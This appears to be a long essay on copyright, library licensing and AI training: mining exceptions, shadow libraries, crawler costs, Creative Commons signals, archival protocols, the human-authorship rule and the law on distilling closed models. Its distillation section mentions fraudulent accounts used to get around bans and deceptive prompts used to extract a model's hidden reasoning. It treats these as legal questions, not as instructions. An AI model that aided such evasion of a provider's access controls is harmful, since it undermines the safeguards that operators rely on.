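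After ChatGPT appeared, vendors began to add clauses about AI to their licences. In March 2024 the International Coalition of Library Consortia, whose members are groups of libraries that buy together, responded with principles for its negotiators. *International Coalition of Library Consortia (ICOLC) Releases Statement on AI in Licensing* (Price, 2024) reproduces them. The most important is that licences should permit any legal use of AI for non-commercial research, teaching and learning, and for equitable access to information. Under the principles, multi-year agreements should also let libraries reopen the AI terms as law and technology change, and vendors should not ban things they could never detect or make libraries newly liable for what their readers do.

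These demands are much narrower than the Library Copyright Alliance's view of fair use, which also covers commercial developers. They are not binding, and a vendor whose journal every chemist needs can ignore them. But a consortium that buys for fifty universities has a better chance of getting a clause removed than a single librarian does.

IFLA, which represents libraries worldwide, issued a statement on copyright and AI on 4 April 2025. It asked libraries in countries with unsuitable laws to campaign for wider research exceptions. These would let people mine works they have legally accessed or acquired, "including for the training of AI". IFLA also asked vendors not to use contracts to block legal exceptions, and endorsed the consortia's principles. It linked access to fairness, because a model trained on a narrow selection of material may be biased.

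IFLA wants governments to deal with the ethical problems of AI through laws other than copyright, which it says should not serve as a "blunt force tool". Szpunar (2026) similarly observes in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that intellectual property law can address only a small fraction of the effects AI will have on society.

Some countries already prevent contracts from restricting text and data mining. Britain has done so for non-commercial research since 2014, and Singapore's 2021 law also covers commercial users. In the United States, the Association of Research Libraries has asked for legislation but thinks it unlikely for now, so it recommends a guide that helps librarians negotiate contracts.

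### An example: training a model on licensed journals

Suppose a university library subscribes to 3,000 journals and wants to train a small model on four million of their articles. Chemists will use the model to find reactions and summarise earlier work. The library will run it on its own computers and charge nothing.

It has a good case under American copyright law. The purpose is research, the articles are mostly factual, and training needs their full text. The effect on the market is less certain. If the model recites articles, students may stop opening the journals. Publishers have also begun to sell licences for AI training, and Mills reads *ROSS* as ruling out fair use wherever such a market exists or is emerging. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost fees for such licences as market harm, because almost any use would then harm a market. The U.S. Copyright Office's May 2025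 draft of *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* puts non-commercial research that does not reproduce the works in its outputs among the uses most likely to be fair.

A publisher's licence can forbid subscribers to train AI on its articles. Fair use is a defence against a claim of copyright infringement but not against one for breach of contract, so a library that accepts this term signs away a right it has under copyright law. If the library broke the licence, the publisher could sue or, more simply, cut off the whole campus. Most librarians would give up or ask what the publisher would charge for permission.

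A library in Vienna could go ahead with the same project. It has lawful access through its subscription, Article 3 allows the copies for scientific research, and Article 7 makes the contract clause unenforceable. The library must store the copies securely, and the publisher may take reasonable steps to protect its servers from heavy downloading.

Suppose both libraries want to publish the weights so that poorer universities can use the model. Article 3 permits copying for research but does not mention giving anything to the public. If the Munich court is right that a model contains the texts it can reproduce, publishing the weights would also publish any articles the model had memorised. A library would then have to test for memorised text before publishing, and retrain the model if it found much. American courts have not settled this question either.

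| | United States | EU, research (Article 3) | EU, commercial use (Article 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the library copy the articles to train a model? | Probably | Yes | Yes, unless the publisher opts out |
| Does a ban in the licence hold? | Usually | No | Usually |
| May the library publish the weights? | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |

If the university set up a company to sell the model, the column for commercial use would apply. The publisher could then opt out and enforce its licence terms. European law lets libraries defend their own mining without defending OpenAI's. American librarians do not have that choice, which helps to explain why they also defend mining by companies.

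### Training sets made from library books

Libraries can avoid most of these problems by offering books that are out of copyright. In June 2025 the Institutional Data Initiative, based at Harvard's law library, released Institutional Books 1.0. It contains 983,004 volumes that Google had scanned at Harvard, with about 242 billion tokens in more than 250 languages. Microsoft and OpenAI helped pay for the work.

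The same month, EleutherAI and its partners published the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. The collection includes research papers, computer code and books that the Library of Congress and others had digitised. EleutherAI had reason to be careful because the Pile, its widely used 2020 dataset, included the pirated novels of Books3. To test the new collection, the team trained two models with 7 billion weights each. They performed about as well as Meta's first two Llama models of that size, which had used a similar amount of computing power.

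Open Future concluded that public domain and openly licensed works "can power robust AI development". It lists Common Corpus, a multilingual collection of public domain texts that the French start-up Pleias coordinated. It has also proposed a European Books Data Commons that libraries would govern.

The results are impressive for small models, but the scale is modest. Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens are about 150 times as many as Harvard's books contain. At roughly four bytes a token, the Common Pile holds about 2 trillion, a little over a twentieth of Qwen3's total. Age is a further limit. A model that learned medicine from Harvard's books alone would know nothing about antibiotics, and it would pick up the prejudices of the nineteenth century along with its prose. Open Future acknowledged this weakness when Common Corpus came out. So libraries that publish old books still need the right to mine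 new ones. (Harvard's librarians decided what to publish, but archives full of private letters raise harder questions about who should agree to it.)

### Shadow libraries

Some people in the access-to-knowledge movement gave up on exceptions and licences long ago. Library Genesis, which began in Russia around 2008, offers millions of pirated books. Alexandra Elbakyan, a student in Kazakhstan who could not afford the articles she needed, started Sci-Hub in 2011 to do the same for research papers. People call such sites shadow libraries. The American programmer Aaron Swartz had already argued for this kind of copying in his 2008 *Guerilla Open Access Manifesto*, which said "There is no justice in following unjust laws" and urged people with access to journals to copy them for everyone else.

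Many librarians share the grievance that a researcher at a poor university may have no lawful way to read a paper that taxpayers funded, while she can get it from Sci-Hub in seconds. The movement's lawful wing has worked on open access journals and treaties for two decades but has not yet given her the same access.

Shadow libraries have become suppliers to AI companies. In a blog post in January 2025, the operators of Anna's Archive, a site that gathers the collections of several others, wrote that they had given fast access to about 30 companies in return for money or more data. Most of the companies were Chinese, and most developed language models. The operators called for shorter copyright terms and argued that Western countries would fall behind in AI without them. People who set out to help poor students may not have expected Meta to use their collections, but the principle that anyone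 may copy anything applies to large companies too.

Mainstream libraries keep to works that they have bought, borrowed or licensed. IFLA sets the limit at works "legally accessed or acquired", and Szpunar would set the same limit. Libraries can also be held accountable, since a publisher can sue HathiTrust and a family can ask an archive to withdraw a letter, whereas the people behind Anna's Archive are anonymous.

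The Internet Archive scanned printed books it owned and lent out the scans, in principle to one reader at a time for each copy. Four publishers sued, and in September 2024 the same appeals court that had approved the HathiTrust and Google Books scanning projects ruled that this was not fair use, because the scans took the place of e-books that publishers sell. An American library may therefore scan a copyrighted book for a computer to analyse, but generally may not lend the scan to a person.

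### What cheap training data means for safety

Broad mining rights make models cheaper to build, which helps small developers most. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered authors a deal in which an AI company would pay $5,000 a title for three years' use, split between author and publisher. At that price, a million books would cost $5 billion. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer could instead buy a million second-hand books and scan them. If buying and scanning cost $20 a book, the total would be $20 million. A frontier company might manage either sum, but EleutherAI could not pay billions. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns that the alternative is a "licensing economy" in which multinationals from outside Europe sell AI as a service and creators still do not get a fair share.

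The same saving goes to people who build open models that safety researchers would prefer nobody published. It may not help them much, because computing power costs far more than second-hand books. A Chinese developer that publishes its weights, such as Z.ai, may also pay little attention to American copyright rulings. Strict copyright would therefore probably hold back American universities more than it would Z.ai.

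The safety case for restricting release also doesn't depend on copyright. A model whose developer had paid for all its training text would be just as hard to recall, and its safeguards would be just as easy to remove. None of the measures Amodei proposed in July concerns books or journals.

Copyright would also keep the wrong texts out of training data. It protects an author's wording but not facts, so it cannot keep a model from learning how a virus spreads. A company can buy a licence for a virology textbook and needs none for most reports by American government scientists, but a romance novel has far stronger protection than either. Safety researchers who want to exclude dangerous material need a rule based on what a text contains rather than who owns it.

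## Why do some libraries and Creative Commons now want conditions on AI use?

Copyright law may let a company train a model on a library's collection, but it does not oblige the library to help. Since 2025, part of the open movement has attached conditions to that help. Creative Commons, whose licences let people copy a work without asking, is drafting a contract for AI developers to sign. Twelve American research libraries have agreed that, by default, they will not let companies use their archives for broad commercial training. Their reasons include both principle and the cost of keeping a website running.

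### What crawlers cost

A crawler is a program that visits web pages one after another and copies them. Website owners long tolerated search engines' crawlers because search engines sent them readers. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026), in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, argue that this bargain has broken down because AI companies take the content and send back far fewer visitors. Lisa Macpherson works for Public Knowledge, an American digital rights group, and Anna Tumadóttir is the chief executive of Creative Commons.

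In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, reported that the bandwidth it used for images and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of bots. Bots made about 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic. People tend to read popular articles, which the foundation stores on servers near them, while bots also request obscure pages that have to come from the main data centres. Authors Alliance's *Library and Archives 101* (2026) adds that human page views fell over the same period.

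Smaller institutions have less exact figures. In 2025, the Confederation of Open Access Repositories surveyed sites that store research papers, and over 90% of the 66 that replied had encountered aggressive bots, usually more than once a week. The GLAM-E Lab, a research group that works with museums and archives, received survey responses from 43 cultural institutions the same year. Traffic had recently risen at 39 of them, and 27 blamed bots collecting AI training data. The problem is common, but these surveys can't reliably measure its extent because institutions that have it are more likely to respond and many bots hide who sent them.

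Librarians at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill tried to stop crawlers by blocking individual visitors, slowing down requests, giving some regions priority and buying a commercial firewall. According to Authors Alliance, the crawlers adapted each time, for instance by sending requests through home internet connections. The library eventually adopted a service that checks whether each visitor is using a real browser. Duke University's libraries make a visitor's computer solve a small puzzle. If the puzzle takes one second, a reader hardly notices, but a crawler that changes its identity with every request has to solve it every time, and five million pages would take 58 days of computing.

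Asking crawlers to stay away works less well. Macpherson and Tumadóttir cite a finding that 30% of scrapes ignore the instructions in a site's robots.txt file. The figure comes from TollBit, which helps publishers charge crawlers and so benefits when those instructions are ignored.

Many owners have closed their sites to crawlers. In 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit training data, examined C4, a widely used collection of web text. Owners had fully restricted more than 28% of its most important and best-maintained sources, most of them within a year. Some publishers also restrict web archives because they fear that AI companies will take articles from the archived copies. In January 2026 Nieman Lab, which covers journalism, counted 241 news sites that disallowed at least one of the Internet Archive's crawlers, though one American company owned 87% of them.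 If a newspaper changes an article on one of those sites without notice, there may be no independent copy to show what it originally said.

Creative Commons' *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026) calls such measures "defensive enclosure". They include prices and licences as well as blocking. X (formerly Twitter) started charging for bulk access to posts, which hurt researchers. The computing society ACM now recommends a licence that bars commercial use and adaptations. Creative Commons objects that these tools treat all machine use alike, so an owner who uses them to stop an AI company also stops a historian or a service for blind readers.

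### Charging the crawlers

An owner can also charge AI companies for access. Wikimedia sells structured feeds of its content to Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Perplexity, while everyone else can still read and copy Wikipedia for free. Authors Alliance recommends this arrangement to libraries because the companies pay for a better service and nobody loses access.

Paid crawling lets website owners charge for automated access to their pages. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, started testing a version in July 2025. The site's owner sets a price per request, and a crawler whose operator won't pay gets an error message instead of the page. At a tenth of a cent per page, ten million pages would cost $10,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI but more than a doctoral student could afford. Creative Commons cautiously supported paid crawling in December 2025 but wanted researchers,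 educators and cultural institutions to keep their access.

That month Creative Commons was also working with the group behind Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a standard for writing licence terms that crawlers can read. *CC Signals* (2025) explains that Creative Commons wanted the standard to let developers contribute to shared resources collectively, as well as pay individual owners. A volunteer-run archive of folk songs might get some money from a common fund even if nobody would pay for its pages.

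### How signals were meant to work

Creative Commons dealt with unwelcome machine use of openly licensed work well before ChatGPT. In 2019 journalists reported that IBM had built a dataset for training facial recognition largely from openly licensed photographs on Flickr. Creative Commons replied that copyright was a poor tool for protecting privacy or regulating surveillance. Tumadóttir retells the episode in *A Principled Approach as the Sands Shift* (Harris, 2026) and still agrees with that reply. But she concludes that if copyright cannot balance the interests of people who share work and people who reuse it, Creative Commons should look for other tools.

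Its first attempt relied mostly on manners. Creative Commons' *Introducing CC Signals* (2025) announced the project on 25 June 2025. A preference signal is a machine-readable statement of how a work's owner or keeper wants AI developers to treat it. According to the draft, Creative Commons' *cc-signals* (2025), the keeper of a collection could choose among four:

- **Credit:** the developer cites the collection, and a system that looks up sources when it answers also links to it.
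- **Credit and direct contribution:** the developer also gives the keeper money or help in kind, in proportion to its use and its means.
- **Credit and ecosystem contribution:** the developer gives something back to shared knowledge in general.
- **Credit and openness:** the developer publishes model weights, code or datasets for others to build on.

A museum that wants credit for its 200,000 photographs could add a line to its robots.txt file, or to the technical information its server sends with each page. The line names a kind of use, such as training generative AI, marks it "no", and lists the credit signal as an exception. The museum thus signals to crawlers that can read the line that they may collect the photographs for training if the developer gives credit. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, was already working on the categories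 of use and on a plain "no", and Creative Commons only wanted to add the exceptions.

The signal's legal force would vary. If the museum owns copyright in the photographs and local law requires permission for training, a developer who ignores the signal might be infringing. If the photographs are in the public domain, or an exception covers training, the signal is only a request. Creative Commons still expected many developers to comply. It pointed out that crawlers had mostly respected robots.txt for years, and that people usually follow its licences without being sued. *Why CC Signals* (2025), which Creative Commons published a week after the launch, described the aim as a path "between a free-for-all and an internet of paywalls".

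### Why people wanted more than a request

Creative Commons' *We Asked, You Answered* summarised comments from hundreds of people that August. Many doubted that companies which ignored licences and robots.txt would respond to a polite request. Others wanted a simple way to refuse, or thought the project made AI training look legitimate. Creative Commons admitted that it had designed the signals for keepers of large collections and had not made this clear to individual artists.

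The sceptics had a good point about incentives. If only one developer in ten pays towards an archive's upkeep, all ten can still train on the archive, but the one that paid has less to spend on its model. Some might pay for the sake of their reputation, but competition would discourage the others from paying.

On 23 April 2026, Creative Commons largely agreed with its critics, accepting in its *Update on CC Signals* that signals without enforcement "do not meaningfully shift power". Its staff had also considered adding new terms to the licences, but decided against it for now.

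The main obstacle to setting conditions on AI use through Creative Commons licences is that they only cover acts for which copyright requires permission. A developer who can rely on fair use or a text and data mining exception doesn't need a licence and can ignore its restrictions. Creative Commons could write broader terms, but that would undo the standardisation that made the licences useful. A teacher who sees the badge on a textbook knows what she may do with it without reading anything else, and the organisation's trademark policy stops people from adding restrictions and still calling the work CC-licensed. Licensors also disagree about conditions, since some are happy to have AI developers use their work.

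A new licence also wouldn't affect works already published. Rick Anderson, the university librarian at Brigham Young University, stresses this in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Seven Questions About CC Signals* (2026). Millions of articles carry CC BY, an irrevocable licence that lets anyone reuse a work for any purpose if they credit the author. Anderson thinks authors used their control over their work when they chose that licence, and he asks why they should expect to get it back.

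Creative Commons' advice to authors has hardly changed. Its *Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem*, issued in September 2026, still encourages people to choose the most flexible licence that suits them. Shanna Hollich, who runs Creative Commons' training, gives the practical reason in her slides, *Keeping the Internet Human* (Hollich, 2026): stricter licences get in the way of human readers and do little to prevent AI use. If a biologist forbids adaptations of her textbook, a teacher in Peru is not allowed to publish a translation, but an AI company that relies on fair use can still train on the book.

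### A contract for bulk access

In May 2026 Creative Commons announced that it would instead try to make credit a requirement, starting with AI systems that look up sources, where credit is technically possible. It is also lobbying for opt-outs from AI use that still allow research and preservation. Its most ambitious plan is a legal tool for keepers of open collections that would place more conditions on companies that download in bulk and none on uses in the public interest.

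By November the tool had become a standard contract. Harris (2026), in *Advancing CC Signals*, reports that an organisation could use it when offering bulk access through an API or a dataset download. On 2 and 3 November Creative Commons discussed the draft in Chicago with possible early users, including the Wikimedia Foundation, Cambridge University Press and Assessment, and the Munch Museum in Oslo. Creative Commons plans a public test version for early 2027, though when it launched CC signals it had hoped to have one in November 2025.

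A contract can set conditions on AI use even where copyright cannot. The Munch Museum cannot use copyright to control public-domain pictures, but it owns its servers and can decide who gets a fast connection to them and on what terms. A developer who signs and then breaks those terms has breached the contract, whether or not training is fair use.

A developer who never signs the contract isn't bound by it, and can still crawl the museum's public pages or get the pictures from somebody who has already downloaded them. To make signing worthwhile, the museum must make crawling difficult or offer something better, such as clean files and reliable descriptions. Wikimedia's sales show that large companies will pay for convenience, but a small museum has less to sell.

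Someone also has to decide which uses are in the public interest, and Anderson complains that Creative Commons never defines the phrase. If only non-profit bodies qualified, a university laboratory could qualify while training a model with Google's money, but a company building a free reading aid for blind people could not, which seems backwards.

### What twelve libraries agreed about their archives

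Archivists also have to decide what to do when an AI company asks before using their collections. beSpacific's *Archiving with AI*, a repost from *Library Journal*, reports that companies have offered some libraries money to digitise their collections. According to the University of Virginia Library's *Joining Forces*, Leo Lo, who runs the library, was struck that the companies wanted things like unpublished letters and oral histories, which may exist in only one place.

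His library responded with rules for its own collections, the UVA Archival AI Protocol, and then with a milder agreement that others could join. University of Virginia Library's *Statement of Shared Practice* (2026) runs for twelve months from 3 April 2026. Institutions that sign it sort each request into one of four categories and make the company explain how it will stay within that category. The categories matter because they differ in how easily a library could take something back. If a family asks for a letter to be withdrawn, the library's options are roughly these:

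| Category | What the company does with the letter | How to take it back |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Searches the collection when a user asks a question, and passes the letter to a model to read | Delete the letter from the collection's index |
| Fine-tuning | Trains an existing model a little further on the collection | Discard the fine-tuned version |
| General model training | Mixes the letter into the trillions of words that a new model learns from | Retrain the model without it |
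| Evaluation | Tests a model on the letter | Delete the company's copy |

The signatories prefer retrieval because the library keeps control of the source and can remove it, and users can follow a citation from the answer back to the source. For broad commercial training, where nobody can realistically trace sources or control later use, each library applies "heightened scrutiny and a presumption against approval". The signatories also agree to treat funding for scanning and permission for training as separate deals, so that a company cannot get permission to train just by paying for scanning.

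The Statement is not a contract, and a library may approve any request it likes or leave at any time. It covers only new requests involving archives, manuscripts, rare books and similar collections. Members share a confidential record of the kinds of request they receive, but it leaves out all prices, probably because institutions that agreed on prices could break competition law. A library can therefore learn whether others have had similar offers, but not whether it is being underpaid. The agreement expires on 3 April 2027 unless members renew it.

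University of Virginia Library's *Frequently asked questions about the AI Statement of Shared Practice* lists twelve founding signatories, including Duke, Northwestern and Virginia itself. The statement gives a library that needs money an accepted reason to refuse an offer and a few colleagues to ask for advice. In WashU Libraries' *Statement of Shared Practice on AI Training Models and Archival Collections*, the librarian Mimi Calter says that tackling these questions as a group "helps us all go further".

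### Does a condition betray openness?

Creative Commons admits that the open movement may be unable to settle whether to control AI uses beyond copyright. Some members see any such control as a betrayal, others as an imperative. Dave Hansen of Authors Alliance makes the fullest case against control. He criticises Virginia's own Protocol, which is much stricter than the shared Statement.

Hansen argues that librarians do not ask what readers will do with a book or refuse to serve students who cite sources badly. Editors and universities deal with misuse afterwards. Virginia's Protocol requires developers to trace a model's answers to individual items in the archive. Hansen replies that existing methods can only estimate how much a training document influenced an answer, so requiring exact tracing amounts to a ban. He would welcome proper citations from systems that use retrieval.

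He also worries that a library hoping to sell access to AI companies has a reason to keep its collection off the open web, because nobody pays for what they can download. Everyone would then lose access so that the library could bargain with a few companies. He accepts limits on crawling that treat all visitors alike, and restrictions on particular papers that could hurt someone.

Library associations have long complained about publishers' licences that forbid what fair use allows, and a contract that puts this limit on AI developers works the same way. Creative Commons would exempt public-interest uses, which publishers often do not, but how much the exemption protects depends on how those uses are defined.

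Virginia's library replies that an archive differs from a lending library because donors handed over private papers on particular terms and could not have imagined AI training. The library therefore calls training a "disposition decision", an archivist's term for deciding what finally happens to a record, rather than a decision about who may read it.

The national library of the Netherlands (KB) shows how a condition on AI use can keep material open to readers. Its agreements with rights holders let it put copyrighted newspapers online for private use and research, but not for AI training. Hansen had cited the library as an example of unfair restriction, and later corrected part of his account. Steven Claeyssens, a curator there, replied to him in an email exchange, *Tech Company GLAM collection training requests* (Claeyssens and Hansen, 2026). He wrote that if AI companies break the terms,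 they put the agreements under pressure, and readers could lose access to the newspapers. He also said there were signs that large companies had crawled some of them anyway. The developers of GPT-NL, a Dutch language model with government backing, asked what they were allowed to use and ended up with less material.

Conditional access is better than none in a case like that, because the rights holders could otherwise withdraw. The same is true for a donor who would destroy her letters rather than let a chatbot use them. The argument is much weaker for an eighteenth-century map that is already online, because a new condition can only make access worse. Virginia's Statement covers both kinds of material. Creative Commons seems aware of the danger. Its *Takeaways from a London Workshop on CC Signals* warns that new tools could go too far to satisfy creators and leave shared knowledge worse off.

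### Two arguments from irreversibility

According to University of Virginia Library's *Protecting what remains*, the main rule in Virginia's Protocol begins "Irreversible models do not get access", but makes exceptions for developers who can trace sources and stop further use on request. Safety researchers say something similar about publishing weights. A mistake in giving an irreversible model access or in publishing weights can't be corrected later, so it makes sense to ask hard questions beforehand.

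Archivists and safety researchers are trying to protect different things. An archivist wants to preserve the link between a letter and its writer, honor the donor's trust, and get something back for the institution that looked after the letter. Training breaks that link even if the resulting model is harmless. A safety researcher wants to protect people whom a finished model might help someone attack. A model that writes working exploits would worry her just as much if every donor had agreed to the training and every source had received credit.

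The concerns of libraries and AI safety researchers overlap when access to a collection could harm someone. Hansen, despite his objections, agrees that AI might identify people whom an archive had kept anonymous. An archivist who withholds the records of a women's refuge for that reason is protecting third parties, as a safety researcher would.

Refusing access also works better for an archivist than for an AI company. If the only copy of a diary is in her building and she refuses to share it, no model will learn from it. When a company withholds the weights of a model that can hack, it gains a few months before another developer publishes an equally capable one.

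On the other hand, training is easier to undo than release. As long as a developer keeps its weights private, it can delete the model or retrain it without the diary, though this would be very expensive for a large model. Virginia's Protocol claims a "Right to Stop" that relies on this, under which an archive could demand the model's destruction. Once the developer has published the weights, it can no longer undo the training, and the archive's loss becomes as permanent as the one safety researchers fear.

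Strict conditions on archives could therefore favour closed models. No developer can yet meet the Protocol's requirement to trace answers through general training to individual letters in an archive, but a company like Anthropic could at least promise to stop using a model. EleutherAI could not keep that promise, because it publishes its weights and others could go on using them. Creative Commons' 2025 draft could instead favour open models, since it would let a collection's keeper ask developers to publish their weights as a way of giving something back. An archive that asks for published weights cannot also keep the right to have the model destroyed.

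## Should AI outputs be in the public domain, and may rivals train on them?

In the United States, nobody owns the copyright in text or pictures that a machine made by itself. A company that sells access to a closed model and wants to stop competitors from training on its answers therefore has to rely mainly on contracts and on controlling who can use the model. A museum can similarly set terms for people who download old pictures from its servers, even if it holds no copyright in them.

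### The human-authorship rule

In 2018 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to the US Copyright Office to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He listed the Creativity Machine, a program he had built, as the author and claimed the copyright as the program's owner. The Office refused because no human had made the picture, and Thaler sued its director, Shira Perlmutter.

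A federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Thaler in March 2025. Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026) quotes the court's holding that a work must be authored "in the first instance by a human being" to qualify for copyright. The judges relied on other provisions of the Copyright Act, which assume that authors have lifespans, heirs and signatures. They did not decide whether Thaler himself was the author, because he had waived that argument by naming the machine as author, as Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter* explains.

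People on both sides of the debate asked the Supreme Court to settle the matter, according to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026), but the government's lawyer advised against hearing the case. The Court declined on 2 March 2026 without comment. A refusal to hear a case sets no precedent, so Knobbe Martens goes a little too far in thinking that this one essentially applies the human-authorship rule nationwide. Morgan Lewis says the Court could still take up the question later. In practice, however, the Copyright Office applies the rule to every application in the country.

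Thaler's case was unusual because he claimed no creative part in the picture. Most people who use AI write prompts, choose among the results and edit them. The Copyright Office considered these users in the second part of its study of copyright and AI, published in January 2025, and concluded that, with current tools, prompts alone do not give a user enough control to be the author. In one of its examples, a user prompted Google's Gemini for a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The user had not specified the cat's breed or pose, or requested the human hand that Gemini gave it. The Office compared revising and resubmitting a prompt to re-rolling dice.

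But people can own what they add. A novelist who rewrites half of a chatbot's chapter has copyright in her changes, and an illustrator who has a program colour his drawing keeps his rights in the drawing. The day after publishing its report, the Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, which Kent Keirsey had made by repeatedly marking parts of an image and having software regenerate them. The registration covers his selection and arrangement of the parts, but not the parts themselves.

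### Britain and China

British law has protected some works without a human author since 1988. It treats whoever made the "arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author, and the copyright lasts 50 years. For a chatbot's answer, it is unclear whether that would be the company that trained the model or the customer who typed the question. British courts also expect an original work to reflect its author's own creative choices, which is hard to reconcile with a work that has no human author. In December 2024 the government asked the public whether to keep, clarify or abolish this protection.

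Chinese courts have sometimes reached a similar result by treating the user as the author. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court held that a man owned the copyright in a picture of a young woman that he had made with Stable Diffusion, because his prompts and settings expressed his own choices. It ordered a blogger who had used the picture without permission to pay him 500 yuan, about $70. The US Copyright Office would probably have refused to register the picture.

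### Why open-culture groups want machine-made works left free

When WIPO, the UN's copyright and patent agency, asked for views on AI in 2020, Creative Commons argued that works a machine makes without human creativity belong in the public domain. It reasoned that copyright is meant to encourage people to create, and that programs don't need this incentive. Creative Commons has also accepted that people who use AI as a tool can own the parts that come from their own creative choices.

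Damien Riehl, a lawyer, and Noah Rubin, a programmer, had a computer generate all 68.7 billion twelve-note melodies possible with eight pitches, and in 2020 they gave up any rights in them. If machine-made melodies had copyright, a company could have generated the same melodies and threatened songwriters with lawsuits.

Communia, a European association that campaigns for the public domain, declared in a 2010 manifesto that the public domain is the rule and copyright the exception. On that principle, anyone who wants new rights in AI outputs has to justify them, though Communia was not writing about image generators.

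A similar dispute arose in 2014, when the Wikimedia Foundation refused to take down a picture that a macaque had taken with the photographer David Slater's camera. The foundation considered that a photograph with no human author had no copyright owner. Volunteers at Wikimedia Commons, the foundation's media library, now have a standard public domain notice for pictures made by algorithms.

American library associations have been slightly more open to users owning AI outputs. In its 2023 principles, the Library Copyright Alliance accepted that a user might own an output if their prompts controlled it closely enough, a position it derived from ordinary authorship rules.

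Jason Allen thinks his prompts make him the author of *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture he made with the image generator Midjourney that won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He says it took at least 624 prompts. The Copyright Office refused to register the picture because he would not exclude the machine-made parts from his claim, and he sued in 2024. He complains that other people copy it and he cannot stop them. Artists with disabilities also have a particular interest in whether work made with AI can be copyrighted. The Office cites the singer Randy Travis, who recreated his voice with AI after a stroke, as someone who used the technology as a tool and kept his copyright.

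Allen's effort does not help him much in American law, because the Supreme Court held in 1991 that the work of compiling a phone book does not earn a copyright. Comparing him with a photographer helps him more. The Court accepted in 1884 that a photographer can be an author, and someone who takes 600 pictures and keeps one has not controlled every detail either. Even if Allen is right, this argument protects only people who steer a model towards a result they have in mind, so it gives nobody a claim to the answer a chatbot returns when a customer asks how to reset a router.

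The rule is hard for librarians to apply because a picture file seldom shows whether a person edited the image or whether the generator reproduced somebody else's work. An "AI-generated" label is therefore not enough to establish that anyone may reuse the picture.

### A firm that collects 100,000 answers

Suppose an American firm wants a small model that answers questions about tax forms. It opens an account with the developer of a closed model, sends the model 100,000 questions and saves the answers. If each answer is 1,000 tokens long and the developer charges $10 per million tokens, the answers cost $1,000. The firm then trains an open model, such as Qwen3 14B, to answer the same way.

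Copyright gives the developer very little to sue over, because no human wrote the answers. A publisher might have a claim if some of the answers reproduced its tax guide. OpenAI and Anthropic also assign whatever rights they have in the outputs to their customers, though Anthropic does so only if the customer follows its terms. A developer that tried to use the British rule would therefore first have to explain why it still owned the answers.

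The terms of service are a better basis for a claim. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's require permission, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report. The firm could argue that a tax helper does not compete with a general chatbot. If that argument failed, the developer could close the firm's account and sue for breach of contract, but it might struggle to prove that it had lost much money.

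American courts disagree about how far a contract can restrict copying that copyright law allows. In 1996 an appeals court enforced a licence that banned commercial reuse of a phone directory on CD, even though it assumed the listings had no copyright. In 2024 Judge Alsup, who later decided *Bartz*, rejected X's attempt to stop a company from collecting and selling public posts, because X was in effect trying to create a private copyright system. The firm's position is closer to that of the directory's buyer, since it paid for access and agreed to the terms.

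If the firm published its 100,000 answers, somebody else could download them and train on them without having agreed to the developer's terms. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University collected 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model for less than $500 and published them along with a model called Alpaca. They allowed only non-commercial use, partly because of OpenAI's terms. Nathan Lambert, the researcher who doubted the worst predictions about GLM-5.3, recalls in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that American academics used to worry a lot about such terms, but that nobody took action against smaller developers.

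A trade secret is valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A closed model's weights can qualify, but an answer that any customer can buy usually can't, and American law permits reverse engineering. But an appeals court held in 2020 that using a bot to take millions of public insurance quotes might amount to stealing the secret database behind them, a precedent that could help the developer. The developer would also have a stronger claim if the firm had used deceptive prompts to extract reasoning that the developer hides from users.

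The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that someone entitled to information on a computer does not break this law just by obtaining it for a forbidden purpose. A paying customer who breaks a provider's rule against training on its outputs therefore probably does not violate the Act, but one who returns under false names after a ban may. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* suggests that the Act may fit large distillation campaigns better than trade-secret law, because the distillers use fraudulent accounts to get around restrictions.

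| Developer's claim | Firm with its own paid account | Firm using false accounts after a ban | Stranger who downloads the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Very weak | Very weak | Very weak |
| Terms of service | Fairly strong | Strong | Usually none |
| Trade secrets | Weak | Stronger, especially for hidden reasoning | Weak |
| Computer-access law | Weak | Fairly strong | None |

A contract that bans training on uncopyrighted AI outputs forbids something copyright law allows, as do the journal licences that libraries object to.

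### How much does distillation explain?

Distillation works best when the stronger model, or teacher, provides step-by-step solutions. *The Distillation Game* (2026) measured this with a 3-billion-weight Llama model as the student. The student solved 3.4% of a set of grade-school maths problems after training on questions and bare answers, and between 52% and 55% after training on step-by-step solutions from GPT, Claude or Gemini models. On harder competition problems, the step-by-step solutions helped much less, raising the student's score from 11% to between 12% and 16%. Distillation can quickly give a weak model a simple skill, but it does not make the student as good as the teacher at everything.

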